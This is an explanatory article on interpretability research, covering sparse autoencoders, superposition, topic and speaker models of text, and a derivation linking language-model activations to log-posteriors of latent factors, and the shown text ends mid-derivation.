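# Decomposing language-model activations into interpretable latent factors

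## Activations, features and latent factors

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. To make each prediction, it computes long lists of numbers whose meanings its designers never assigned. Interpretability research tries to find out what these numbers represent. One branch starts from the fact that text has causes, such as the speaker's topic and intention, the tense the grammar requires, and the writer's habits of style. If the model's numbers mix information about these causes, a suitable method might separate that information by cause. The most common method is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites the model's numbers as a sum of a few reusable parts.

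### Tokens, layers and neurons

Before the model runs, a program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model gives each token a starting vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer has two parts. Attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then transforms each token's vector separately. Each part adds its output to the vector it receives, so the vector after any layer is the starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far (Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). Researchers call this running total the residual stream.

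An activation is the vector that the model computes for one token at one layer. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) studies a four-layer model trained on children's stories, in which each activation has 768 numbers. A 100-token story therefore yields 400 activations, or about 300,000 numbers. Because attention moves information between tokens, the activation for "bank" can also reflect whether the preceding text was about rivers or money.

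A direction, which combines many of an activation's numbers in fixed proportions, is more likely to have a clear meaning than any single number. An ideal neuron, or single unit of the network, might be large on the word "blue" and near zero elsewhere, and turning it up would push the model's output towards blue things. Many neurons instead respond strongly to several things with no evident connection, which researchers call polysemanticity. Barez and colleagues point out that no operation in the residual stream treats the individual axes as special, so one could rotate the whole coordinate system without changing the computation that matters. There is then little reason to expect the 300th number of a residual-stream activation to mean anything by itself.

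### A cause in the text and a unit in the dictionary

A latent factor is an unobserved variable in the process that produced the text, such as its topic, its tense or what the speaker wants. It exists before any model processes the text. A feature is one unit of a learned decomposition, consisting of a direction in activation space and a strength at each token. The full set of directions is called the dictionary. The mixing function maps latent factors to activations, and a decomposition is an attempt to invert it. Training an SAE does not establish whether a given feature matches a given factor, so this has to be tested separately.

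The literature uses "feature" to mean several different things. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, list four uses within interpretability: a neuron, a direction, an element of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, and a node in a circuit (a subnetwork that carries out some task). They contrast these with causal representation learning, a field that assumes real latent factors exist and studies when data are sufficient to recover them. The meaning can also vary between papers by the same people. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, define a feature as a property of the text that exists independently of any language model. All three also co-wrote Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, where a feature is a number that one unit of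 a network computes.

Many disputes in the subject are about whether a learned unit corresponds to a latent factor. Suppose a team trains an SAE, finds a unit that is active on deceitful passages, and announces a deception feature. The unit may well respond to deceitful text, but the team needs a good deal more evidence to show that it has isolated the variable "this speaker is lying". According to Joshi and colleagues, SAE training supports the claim that a sparse set of directions reconstructs the activations well, but doesn't guarantee that it is the only such set. Often it isn't. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers retrain the same SAE on the same data from a different random start, fewer than half of the features may come back. Either each run finds a different part of a much longer list of factors, or some of the features are products of the method.

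### Two hypotheses about directions

The linear representation hypothesis holds that an activation is approximately a weighted sum of fixed directions:

x ≈ a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + a₃f₃ + … = Σⱼ aⱼfⱼ

Here x is the activation, fⱼ is a direction that stays the same for every token, and aⱼ is its strength, which varies from token to token. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to word vectors, which predate today's models. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector near the one for "queen".

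The weak form of the hypothesis, which covers only some concepts, has decent support. Simple linear classifiers can detect many properties from activations, and adding a direction to the activations can change what a model writes. The strong form, which covers every concept, looks false. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) argues that some features need two or more dimensions at once, so a single direction with a single strength cannot express them.

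Garg and colleagues distinguish two claims that people usually conflate. Linear representation is the claim that the activation is the sum above. Linear accessibility is the claim that one can recover a feature's strength by multiplying the activation's numbers by fixed weights and adding up the results. The first does not guarantee the second, because a reading for one feature also includes a little of every other active feature whose direction overlaps with those weights.

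That overlap matters because of the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model represents far more features than its activations have dimensions. A 768-dimensional space can hold only 768 directions at right angles to one another, but vastly more that are nearly at right angles. Features stored along these nearly perpendicular directions interfere with one another, though the interference stays small as long as few are active together. If feature strengths lie between −1 and 1, at most k features are active, and each overlap is below ε/k, the total error in reading any feature stays below ε. Garg and colleagues use this kind of argument to prove that about k² log m dimensions are enough to store m features so that they can be read linearly, and that the number of dimensions cannot be much lower. If the features don't have to be linearly readable, about k log(m/k) dimensions are enough.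 In both cases, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

Superposition is possible and would explain why neurons respond to unrelated things, but it remains a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues note that polysemantic neurons can arise even when features do not outnumber neurons, so finding such neurons does not prove superposition.

### The sparse autoencoder

If activations really are sums of a few directions from a long list, one can try to learn the list. A standard SAE does this with an encoder and a decoder:

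a = ReLU(W x + b)

x̂ = Σⱼ aⱼfⱼ + c

The encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix W, adds an offset b, and applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is one strength per feature. The decoder then adds up the directions, each scaled by its strength, with an offset c. Training adjusts W, b, c and all the directions to minimise a loss with two terms:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ |aⱼ|

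The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the strengths, weighted by λ. Training uses this sum because a count of active features, though a more direct measure of sparsity, does not change under small adjustments and so provides no gradient. Designers also fix the length of every direction at one, because otherwise the network could reduce the penalty by halving all the strengths and doubling the lengths of all the directions, without becoming any sparser.

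This loss rewards reconstruction and sparsity, and none of its terms refer to topics, tenses or speakers. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues stress that reconstructing activations sparsely is different from recovering the underlying factors.

The technique came from neuroscience and signal processing, where researchers in the 1990s broke natural images into sparse parts and compared the parts with cells in the visual cortex. Its use on language models grew quickly in 2023 with two papers, one by Cunningham and colleagues and one by Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic. Peng and colleagues recount that early SAEs on a one-layer model gave features for subjects such as Arabic text and citations in scientific papers. In 2024 Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic scaled the method up to a commercial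 model, and when they amplified one feature, the chatbot kept mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to GPT-4 the same year. Researchers now use the plain L1 version from that period mainly as a baseline.

### An example in two dimensions

Take a dictionary of three directions in a plane, f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (0, 1) and f₃ = (0.6, 0.8), each of length one. The activation x = (1.2, 1.6) then has two simple readings, both exact:

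- x = 2f₃, with an L1 cost of 2.
- x = 1.2f₁ + 1.6f₂, with an L1 cost of 1.2 + 1.6 = 2.8.

A mixed reading that uses t units of f₃ and makes up the rest with the other two directions has a penalty of 2.8 − 0.4t, which falls steadily until t = 2. No reading can have a penalty below 2, because x has length 2 and a sum of unit-length directions cannot be longer than their total strength. The penalty is therefore smallest for 2f₃.

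Whether f₃ is the right answer depends on what produced the data. Suppose f₁ is "red" and f₂ is "triangle". In a driving manual, the two occur together because the text is about warning signs, so they have a single cause, which f₃ represents. In a geometry exercise, somebody picked the colour and the shape separately, so there are two causes and f₃ matches neither. The activation is (1.2, 1.6) in both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish them. The penalty favours f₃ because it builds in an assumption about the data, roughly that few causes are at work in any one place.

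Using f₃ can give a lower penalty even when the activation does not lie along f₃. For example, 1.25f₃ + 0.25f₁ reconstructs the activation (1, 1) with a penalty of 1.5, while f₁ + f₂ has a penalty of 2. Bussmann and colleagues use the term "feature composition" for merging "red" and "triangle" into one unit in this way.

The penalty also makes the SAE underestimate the strength of a feature that is fully present. With λ = 0.2, the strength of f₃ that minimises (2 − a)² + 0.2a is 1.9 instead of 2. This underestimation is called shrinkage, and removing it was one motive for the newer designs.

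### BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs

A TopK SAE removes the shrinkage by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest strengths for each token. It still makes the same assumption about causes. With k = 1, only f₃ can rebuild (1.2, 1.6), and with k = 2, both readings have zero error, so the loss is the same for both.

A fixed k also gives every token the same number of active features, even though some tokens carry more information than others. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) relaxes this constraint by keeping the n × k largest feature strengths across a batch of n tokens, so the number of active features averages k per token but can vary. One such SAE activated a single feature on some tokens and more than 80 on others. After training, a fixed threshold replaces this selection, so a token's features no longer depend on the other tokens in its batch.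 BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK on two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. On Gemma, it also had lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU, a design with a learned threshold for every feature, but in most settings JumpReLU's reconstructions disturbed the model's predictions less.

Later designs, including the one in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), build on BatchTopK. *Priors in Time* (2025) points out that BatchTopK still treats each token's strengths as independent of those of neighbouring tokens.

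Matryoshka SAEs address feature absorption, a problem that gets worse as dictionaries grow. In the model of children's stories, an SAE with 300 features had one for female words, active on "she", "girl" and names like "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature was not active on "Lily". A separate "Lily" feature was active instead, and its direction already included the female part. Absorption follows directly from sparsity, because using one active feature is sparser than using two. It leaves the general feature inactive on an arbitrary set of tokens that it should cover.

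To remedy this, Bussmann and colleagues propose training nested dictionaries together. In their main experiment, on Gemma-2-2B, the first 2,048 features must reconstruct the activation alone, then the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. The loss is the sum of the errors at every stage. An early feature that fails to fire on some of its cases therefore raises the loss, because the early reconstructions lack the specialised features that would cover those cases. The same applies to the two-dimensional example. If red things and triangles also occur separately and the first stage has room for two features, using one of them for f₃ leaves either plain red or plain triangles without a proper reconstruction.

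At 40 active features per token, the Matryoshka SAE explained 70% of the variance in the activations, compared with 72% for BatchTopK, and took about 50% longer to train. However, its absorption rate on a first-letter test was 0.05, against 0.49 for BatchTopK. That reduction is worth the longer training and slightly lower explained variance for anyone who wants to interpret the features. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes, though, that nesting does not ensure that different training runs produce the same features.

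### The common measures

Nobody has a list of the true factors behind a language model's activations, so researchers score SAEs by proxies. (How reliable the proxies are is itself in dispute.)

Variance explained is the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction captures. A low score shows that the dictionary misses much of the variance, but a high score reveals little about the individual features. In the two-dimensional example, both readings score 100%. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2025) gives the extreme case of an infinitely wide SAE with one active feature per token, which could reconstruct every activation perfectly and explain nothing. Loss recovered measures how well the model still predicts the next token when the reconstruction replaces the activation, on a scale where 0 means deleting the activation and 1 means leaving it unchanged. This is more relevant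 because it tests whether the reconstruction keeps the information that later layers use, but it also scores the dictionary as a whole.

Sparse probing tests how well a few features can identify a particular concept. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a label, such as the language of a text or the profession of the person it describes. The researcher picks the k features whose average strength differs most between texts with the label and texts without it, and trains a probe on those alone. High accuracy at k = 1 means that a single feature tracks the label. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports 72% accuracy with one feature and 85% with five on one public SAE for Gemma-2-2B. The method can only find concepts that somebody thought to label, and the feature it finds may track something that is only correlated with the label. High accuracy also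 doesn't show that the model uses the information. Joshi and colleagues report that probes predict parts of speech from the older model BERT with over 97% accuracy, but that BERT's word predictions barely suffered when another team removed the information such probes rely on.

The automated interpretability score measures whether a feature has a describable meaning. A language model writes a description of the feature from texts that activate it. A judge, also a language model, then uses the description to predict which new texts will activate the feature, and the score is the accuracy of those predictions. A good score shows that the description separates active from inactive cases in the sample, but not that it names a cause of the text or fits only this feature. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) warns that a dictionary can hold features that are each interpretable but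 not clearly distinct from one another.

Steering, like measuring loss recovered, intervenes in the running model, but it changes a single feature instead of replacing the whole activation. The researcher adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations as the model generates text and observes what changes. The edit should be made to the original activation, giving x + c·fⱼ, because substituting an edited reconstruction also introduces the SAE's own error, whose effect is hard to separate from that of the edit. If the output shifts as predicted, the direction has a causal effect under the conditions tested, which correlation cannot establish.

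Even if intervening along a direction changes a model's output, the model does not necessarily use that direction without the intervention. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an example from Makelov and colleagues in which the direction had two components. One tracked the concept but had no connection to the output, and the other could affect the output but was normally dormant. Intervening along the combined direction changed the model's answer through a mechanism that the model had not been using.

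## Models of a speaker: text generated from hidden causes

Checking whether a feature matches a latent factor requires an account of what the factors are and how they produce words. A generative model provides one by describing a random procedure for producing text, with some steps hidden from the reader. Statistical inference then works backwards from the words to the probable values of the hidden steps. Such models long predate SAEs for language models, and the newer ones keep many of the older ones' assumptions, including some doubtful ones.

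### Word classes and topics

A hidden Markov model produces a rough kind of grammar. Every word has a hidden class, such as determiner, noun or verb. Each class depends only on the class before it, and each word depends only on its own class:

P(words, classes) = Πᵢ P(cᵢ | cᵢ₋₁) P(wᵢ | cᵢ)

If determiners mostly lead to nouns and nouns to verbs, the words come out in a plausible order. But the text won't stay on one topic, because producing "enzyme" once doesn't make "protein" more likely to be the next noun.

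A reader who knows these probabilities can keep a running estimate of how likely each class is to be the current one. For each new word, the reader applies the transition probabilities to the previous estimate, multiplies each class's probability by the chance that that class would produce the word, and rescales the results to add up to one.

Topic models have the opposite strengths. *Latent Dirichlet Allocation* (Blei, Ng and Jordan, 2003) introduced the best-known one, in which a topic is a probability distribution over the vocabulary. The model draws each document's topic proportions, say 70% genetics and 30% statistics, from a Dirichlet distribution (a distribution over sets of shares that add up to one). For each word, it draws a topic according to those proportions, then a word from that topic. Word order plays no part, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" are equally probable. But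 the proportions stay the same for the whole document, so a text that has mentioned enzymes is likely to mention proteins. The model thus already has a slow variable, drawn once per document, and a fast one, drawn again for each word.

In a footnote, Blei and colleagues make no "epistemological claims" about their topics beyond their use in representing distributions over words. That caution is sensible because the method can turn any group of words that tend to occur in the same documents into a topic, and such words may share a dialect instead of a subject.

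### A phrase from the combined model

In 2004, Griffiths, Steyvers and colleagues joined the two models in *Integrating Topics and Syntax*. Their model is a Markov chain over word classes. One class draws its words from the document's topics, and each of the others has a fixed list of words. They also considered two simpler combinations: a mixture, where each word follows either grammar or topic, and a product, where each word follows both. They rejected these because all words obey grammar but only content words depend on the topic.

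The words in the phrase "network used for images" come from the paper's illustration, but the probabilities here are invented. Suppose the document's proportions are 0.5 for neural networks, 0.4 for images and 0.1 for kernel methods, and the chain starts in the special class.

1. Draw a topic, neural networks (0.5), and from it the word "network" (0.3).
2. Move to the class of participles (0.8) and draw "used" (0.4).
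3. Move to the class of prepositions (0.9) and draw "for" (0.25).
4. Move back to the special class (1.0), draw the topic of images (0.4), and from it the word "images" (0.2).

Multiplying all the numbers gives a probability of about 0.0009 for this route to the phrase. In a document mostly about kernel methods, the same path through the classes might give "kernel used for images", because the classes provide a template whose blanks are filled with words from the document's topics.

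Griffiths and colleagues fitted the combined model to about 13 million words of English without grammatical labels. The topic model alone filled its topics with "the", "of" and "and". The combined model put prepositions, pronouns and past-tense verbs into separate classes, and left topics with words such as "blood", "heart" and "pressure". It assigned only about 20% of the words to topics.

In a second experiment, on 1,713 papers from a machine-learning conference, the method put "model" and "algorithm" among the syntactic classes because nearly every paper uses them. So the method separates words whose frequency varies between documents from words whose frequency doesn't. That division comes close to content versus grammar in a varied collection, but not in a specialised one.

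In *Syntactic Topic Models*, Boyd-Graber and Blei later dropped the choice between the two sources and required each word to fit both its grammatical position and the document's themes. This makes inference harder, but it is closer to how people write. Which verb a writer uses, for example, depends on the subject matter as well as the grammar.

### One intention behind a whole message

Topics describe what a text is about, but a speaker also has a reason for producing it. *A Latent Space Theory for Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Jiang, 2023) models this reason as an intention θ drawn from a prior distribution. The message x is then drawn from the distribution q(x | θ). A message is unambiguous if only one intention could have produced it, as with a computer program. Otherwise, its ambiguity ε is the largest probability that the intention is something other than the true one.

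Longer texts consist of several messages, each with its own intention, and coherent combinations of intentions are more probable than incoherent ones. When two independent messages share an intention, Jiang gives their combined ambiguity as ε₁ε₂, so two messages with 10% ambiguity each would leave 1%. This is an approximation; with two candidate intentions that were equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.81), or about 1.2%. The error can be much larger. If each message leaves a 50:50 choice between the same two intentions, the two messages together still leave 50% ambiguity, but the product formula gives 25%.

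Jiang's other result is sounder. If a language model has learned the distribution of text perfectly, the probability it gives to any reply differs by at most ε from the probability under the true intention. This is because the model's prediction is a weighted average over intentions, and the wrong ones have a total weight of at most ε. When the prompt is clear, the model therefore replies almost as if it had been told the intention.

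Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, use a hidden concept for each document, which sets the transition probabilities of a hidden Markov model. They wanted to explain why a language model can pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", GPT-3's most probable continuation of "Marie Curie was" is "Polish". Short biographies often go from a name to a nationality and then to an occupation, and a model that has learned this pattern can recognise it in the prompt. The prediction averages over concepts:

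p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

As examples accumulate, the second factor concentrates on the right concept, provided that each example carries enough evidence against the alternatives. That evidence has to outweigh the misleading effect of abrupt jumps between examples, such as from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", which are rare in real biographies. If some alternatives are too similar to rule out, they also predict nearly the same words, and under some further conditions the extra error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/k, where k is the length of an example. A language model can therefore predict well without identifying which concept produced the text, so its activations may not reveal that concept.

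In a small artificial language with five concepts, transformers learned from examples in the prompt. They failed when the training text came from a single concept or when the prompts came from concepts absent from training. Xie and colleagues suggest splitting the concept into semantics and syntax, so that a model could handle new combinations of familiar semantics and syntax. Any decomposition of activations needs a similar split, because it can't recover parts from a concept represented as a single indivisible label.

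### Beliefs, desires and intentions

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, divides the cause of a message further, using a standard philosophical model of action. A writer has beliefs B about the world and desires D about how it should be. These lead to a communicative intention I, and the intention leads to an utterance U:

(B, D) → I → U

A language model receives only the utterances, but inferring the earlier steps that produced them can help it predict what comes next. For example, an author who starts a sentence about the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient probably holds other unusual beliefs, which affect the rest of the text.

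Andreas tested the idea on an artificial encyclopedia. A-type authors wrote propositions from one set, B-type authors wrote from another, and O-type authors believed both sets, contradictions included. Each of the 10,000 articles had one author and ten propositions, with no label for the author's type. Andreas trained a small recurrent network on the articles and then fitted a linear probe to its internal state at the fifth proposition. The probe identified the author's type with 98% accuracy. That is about as good as possible if the two sets are equally large and don't overlap, because one O-type author in 16 will happen to take all five propositions from a single set and be indistinguishable from an A- or B-type. The state also affected the output. When the network started from the average state for A-type articles, it wrote A-type text 89% of the time.

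The evidence Andreas collects from real text is narrower. Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews and found one unit that predicted with 92% accuracy whether a film review was positive. Fixing that unit at a high or low value controlled the sentiment of the reviews the network generated. But sentiment is a small part of what a reviewer intends, and Andreas presents such findings as narrow slices of belief and intention. Some training text, such as the output of automated processes, has no communicative intention behind it. Training without labels can also settle on the wrong hidden variables, partly because several choices may explain the text equally well.

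### The speaker model and its two assumptions

The preceding models concern text, and say nothing about where a language model stores its hidden causes. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, add this link. Their speaker chooses each token in light of several things: what the speaker intends, what has already been said, what the grammar requires, and personal habits such as accent and linguistic style. They sort these factors into high-level variables hₜ, which do not depend on the particular token, and low-level variables lₜ, which do. Meaning and intent are their examples of the first, and a word's grammatical gender is an example of the second. The next token is a function of the earlier tokens and both sets of variables:

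τₜ = φ(τ₁, …, τₜ₋₁, hₜ, lₜ)

A language model then reads the tokens and computes an activation xₜ at some layer. The link is a mixing function g, which they assume is invertible:

xₜ = g(hₜ, lₜ)

Invertibility means that different values of the variables always give different activations, so one could in principle recover hₜ and lₜ from xₜ. It doesn't provide a method for doing so, or for determining which part of the activation belongs to which variable. The paper makes two assumptions to address this.

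**Temporal consistency** means that any two tokens t and t′ from the same sequence have similar high-level variables, hₜ ≈ hₜ′. In the sentence "Photosynthesis is the process by which plants convert sunlight into energy", a variable for plant biology should keep its value throughout, while a variable for plural nouns should matter only at "plants".

**Hierarchical representation.** The high-level variables alone nearly determine the activation, and the low-level ones supply the rest:

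0 = ‖g(hₜ, lₜ) − xₜ‖ ≤ ‖g(hₜ, 0) − xₜ‖ ≤ ε

Setting lₜ to zero removes the low-level information, and the resulting activation may be wrong by at most ε. The strictness of this condition depends on ε, whose value is not specified in the model. If ε is small, slow information has to account for most of every activation, but if ε is large enough, almost any division would meet this condition.

Bhalla and colleagues turn these assumptions into a training method that rewards one group of features for staying similar on adjacent tokens. Their generative model gives no probabilities for hₜ or lₜ, so it can't be used to generate sentences, unlike the model of Griffiths and colleagues. It is more flexible than that model in one respect, because every token can depend on both kinds of variable. The assumptions separate what lasts across tokens from what doesn't. The idea that this also separates semantics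 from syntax is an additional claim about language.

### Topics that shift and grammar that lasts

Taken literally, temporal consistency is false for any text that changes the subject. *Hidden Topic Markov Models* (Gruber, Weiss and Rosen-Zvi, 2007) had already modelled such changes. In this model, all the words in a sentence share a topic, and the next sentence is likely to keep it. The model predicted documents better than one that assigns each word's topic independently, and it helped identify the meaning of ambiguous words.

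The weaker assumption that the topic rarely changes between neighbouring tokens is much safer. If the topic has a 1% chance of changing at each token, adjacent tokens share a topic at least 99% of the time, but the chance of no change over 100 tokens is only 37%. Topics may also change at several different rates within the same text, since a book has a topic, and so do its paragraphs and sentences. Bhalla and colleagues tried only a single division into high and low levels, and left further levels to future work.

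They also joined four unrelated texts, including a biology question and a letter from Charles Darwin, and plotted the strongest features of their SAE. Most features switched on or off at the boundaries between texts, but some stayed active into later texts. The encoder processes each activation separately, so whatever kept these features active must have been present in the later activations. An activation can therefore keep information about a topic after the speaker has dropped it, which is reasonable for a language model because the topic may return.

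Grammar causes the opposite problem. In "The keys to the cabinet in the hall beside the kitchen are missing", the verb is plural because of "keys", ten words earlier, despite the three singular nouns in between. A hidden Markov model whose classes are just parts of speech does not retain the subject's number that long. A language model has to retain it while the nouns change from cabinet to hall to kitchen, so over that stretch the grammatical variable changes more slowly than much of the meaning. Grammatical variables can last even longer, since a novel may keep the same tense for 300 pages.

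Garden-path sentences, which lead the reader into a wrong analysis, are harder still. In "The old man the boats", most people take "the old man" as a noun phrase until the second "the" shows that "man" is the verb and the sentence means that old people man the boats. By then, a left-to-right transformer has already computed its activation for "man" and can't go back to correct it. If the model recovers, its activation for a later token, such as the second "the" or "boats", must carry the new analysis of the earlier words. *Priors in Time* uses such sentences as a test because parsing them requires context.

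Semantic content can also be short-lived. The word "not" reverses a claim in a single token, and a passing comparison may mention an elephant that never comes up again. Griffiths and colleagues were right that syntactic dependencies are usually short and semantic ones long, but that is a claim about averages and doesn't justify labelling a particular feature as semantic just because it changes slowly.

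### Accent and style

Someone who uses "colour", "lorry" and short sentences on page one will probably still use them on page 200, whatever the subject. By the first assumption, accent and style therefore belong with hₜ, alongside topic and intent, although they are not part of what the speaker means. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) likewise counts abstract style attributes among the hidden variables that a model could infer from context and use for prediction, and its formula treats them like any other hidden variable.

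A method that groups features only by how long they persist should therefore put topic, tense, accent and style into one slow group. A person's accent stays the same when the subject changes, and people with different accents write about the same subject, so a collection of texts that includes examples of both can separate accent from topic. But if all the British writers in a collection wrote about cricket and nobody else did, accent and topic would always occur together, and no amount of text from that collection would show which of them a feature represents.

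### Intentions that the reader has to guess

A language model has access only to a speaker's words, not to the intention behind them. Suppose two people both begin with "I would love to hear more about that", one sincerely and the other sarcastically. Their intentions differ, so hₜ differs, but the activations are identical because the model computes them from the same tokens. No invertible function g can map two different values of hₜ to the same activation when lₜ is the same. The assumption therefore fails if hₜ is the speaker's actual intention. It can hold only if hₜ represents what can be inferred about the intention from the text so far, which may be only a set of probabilities.

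Andreas's encyclopedia illustrates how such probabilities change as a text continues. If the two sets of propositions are again equally large and don't overlap, and the three types of author are equally common, a first proposition from set A rules out a B-type author and leaves a probability of 2/3 for an A-type and 1/3 for an O-type. After n propositions from set A, the probability of an O-type author is 1 / (2ⁿ + 1), which is 20% for n = 2 and 3% for n = 5. A single proposition from set B then raises it to 100%. The author's type stays the same throughout, but the reader's estimate changes with every proposition and jumps at the last one. The activations may therefore lack temporal consistency even when the speaker has it.

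The estimate matters for prediction because the probability of the next token is an average over the possible causes. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* writes this as

Q(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎) = Σ_τ Q(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎, τ) Q(τ | x₍<ₜ₎)

where xₜ is now a token, x₍<ₜ₎ stands for the tokens before it, and τ is the hidden cause. The last factor is the estimate of the cause, and the other is the prediction that would follow if the cause were known. When a language model writes instead of reading, the same estimate applies to its own output. As Andreas points out, the model starts without a commitment to any particular set of beliefs, and each token that it happens to produce narrows down the kind of author who could have written the text.

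Experiments on artificial data suggest that transformers do compute such estimates, and keep the estimates for different causes separate. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) used tokens that each combined symbols from five independent hidden processes, but the network received each token as a single integer. Five separate estimates of three numbers each take 15 numbers, while a joint estimate of all five processes takes 3⁵ = 243. Before training, it took about 100 dimensions to cover 95% of the variance in the activations. Early in training, the activations shrank to fewer dimensions than even the separate estimates required. Even networks with activations of up to 480 numbers, more than enough for the joint estimate, tended to learn the separate ones. However, the processes were independent by design, unlike topic, intent and style.

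*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends this to hidden agents that interact. In one setup with two agents, linear readouts from the last layer explained at least 99.8% of the variance in the ideal estimate for each agent after 50,000 training steps, and at least 83% before any training. A probe can recover much of a hidden cause from an untrained network because the ideal estimates depend on the tokens, and a random network preserves much of the information about the tokens it has read.

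## What next-token prediction makes a model encode

Since a probe can recover much of a hidden cause even from an untrained network, probing alone can't show what training adds. Another approach is to work out what the activations must contain if the model predicts the next token well. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, did this for text produced by discrete latent factors. They concluded that the activation just before the output is approximately a linear mixture of log-posteriors, which are the logarithms of the probabilities of the factors' values given the text so far. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, refined this result so that each factor has its own terms:

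f(x) ≈ A [log p(zᵢ | x)] + b

Here x is the context and f(x) is the activation. The square brackets denote a column listing the log-posterior of every value of every factor, and the matrix A and the vector b are the same for all contexts. If the formula is right, we should look in an activation for how strongly the text so far supports "past tense" or "plural". The formula would also offer one explanation for the linear representation hypothesis.

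### The text and the predictor

The generative model has a configuration z = (z₁, …, zₗ), with one value for each factor, which produces both the context x and the next token y:

p(x, y) = Σ_z p(x | z) p(y | z) p(z)

The factors can depend on one another in any way, but once z is fixed, the next token doesn't depend on the context. So z has to include everything in the context that affects the next token. If a novel is about to repeat a surname from ten pages earlier, the surname itself has to be the value of some factor. The speaker model of Bhalla and colleagues requires less of z, because its speaker can also use the earlier tokens directly.

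The language model predicts with a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities:

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ_y′ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

The vector g(y) holds the output weights for token y, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Both papers assume that training is perfect, so these probabilities equal the true ones. Real models only approximate the true probabilities. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) also points out that a model might predict well from the last few tokens without representing the hidden state.

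### Tense and number in two dimensions

Suppose the context is "The farmer noticed that the sheep" and the next token must be "is", "are", "was" or "were". The context makes past tense 90% likely and plural 80% likely, independently of each other. The log-posteriors are −0.11 for past, −2.30 for present, −0.22 for plural and −1.61 for singular.

Take a model whose activations have only two numbers, with output weights g(is) = (0, 0), g(was) = (1, −1), g(are) = (−1, 2) and g(were) = (0, 1). It predicts correctly if

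f₁ = 2(log p(past) − log p(present)) + (log p(plural) − log p(singular)) = 5.78

f₂ = (log p(past) − log p(present)) + (log p(plural) − log p(singular)) = 3.58

The scores for "is", "was", "are" and "were" are then 0, 2.20, 1.39 and 3.58. Their exponentials are 1, 9, 4 and 36, and dividing by the total of 50 gives 2%, 18%, 8% and 72%. These are the right probabilities. For example, "were" needs both past and plural, which has probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

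Each factor enters the activation through its log-odds, the difference between its two log-posteriors. Both f₁ and f₂ mix tense and number, but the two factors are easy to separate when the weights are known. Subtracting f₂ from f₁ gives 2.20, the log-odds of past tense, and 2f₂ − f₁ gives 1.39, the log-odds of plural. Applying 1/(1 + e^(−log-odds)) converts these back to probabilities of 90% and 80%. Someone who has only the activations must also learn the weights, and many different mixtures would fit the activations.

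Logarithms also make evidence additive. Another word that is ten times as likely with a plural subject as with a singular one adds log 10 = 2.30 to the log-odds of plural, and so moves the activation by (2.30, 2.30). The activation moves by the same amount whether the probability of plural rises from 80% to 98% or from 50% to 91%. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) reports such additivity in 45 small trained transformers that read pairs of tokens with a shared hidden cause. The residual stream after attention was almost exactly a constant plus one term for each token, with negligible interaction between the tokens.

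### The derivation

The general argument has six steps.

1. Because the predictions are correct, the logarithm of the softmax equals the logarithm of the true probability: f(x)·g(y) − log Z(x) = log p(y | x), where Z(x) is the softmax's denominator.
2. By Bayes' rule, log p(y | x) = log p(z | x) + log p(y | z) − log p(z | x, y) for any configuration z. Averaging over configurations with weights p(z | y) gives

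   f(x)·g(y) − log Z(x) = Σ_z p(z | y) log p(z | x) + b_y − h_y(x)

The term b_y doesn't depend on the context. The leftover h_y(x) is the average of log p(z | x, y).
3. Subtracting the same equation for a reference token y₀ removes log Z(x) and leaves (g(y) − g(y₀))·f(x) on the left.
4. If the activation has m numbers, repeating this for m tokens gives m equations. The **diversity** condition requires the m difference vectors g(y) − g(y₀) to be linearly independent, so that the equations have a single solution for f(x). In the example, the tokens are "was" and "are", with "is" as the reference.
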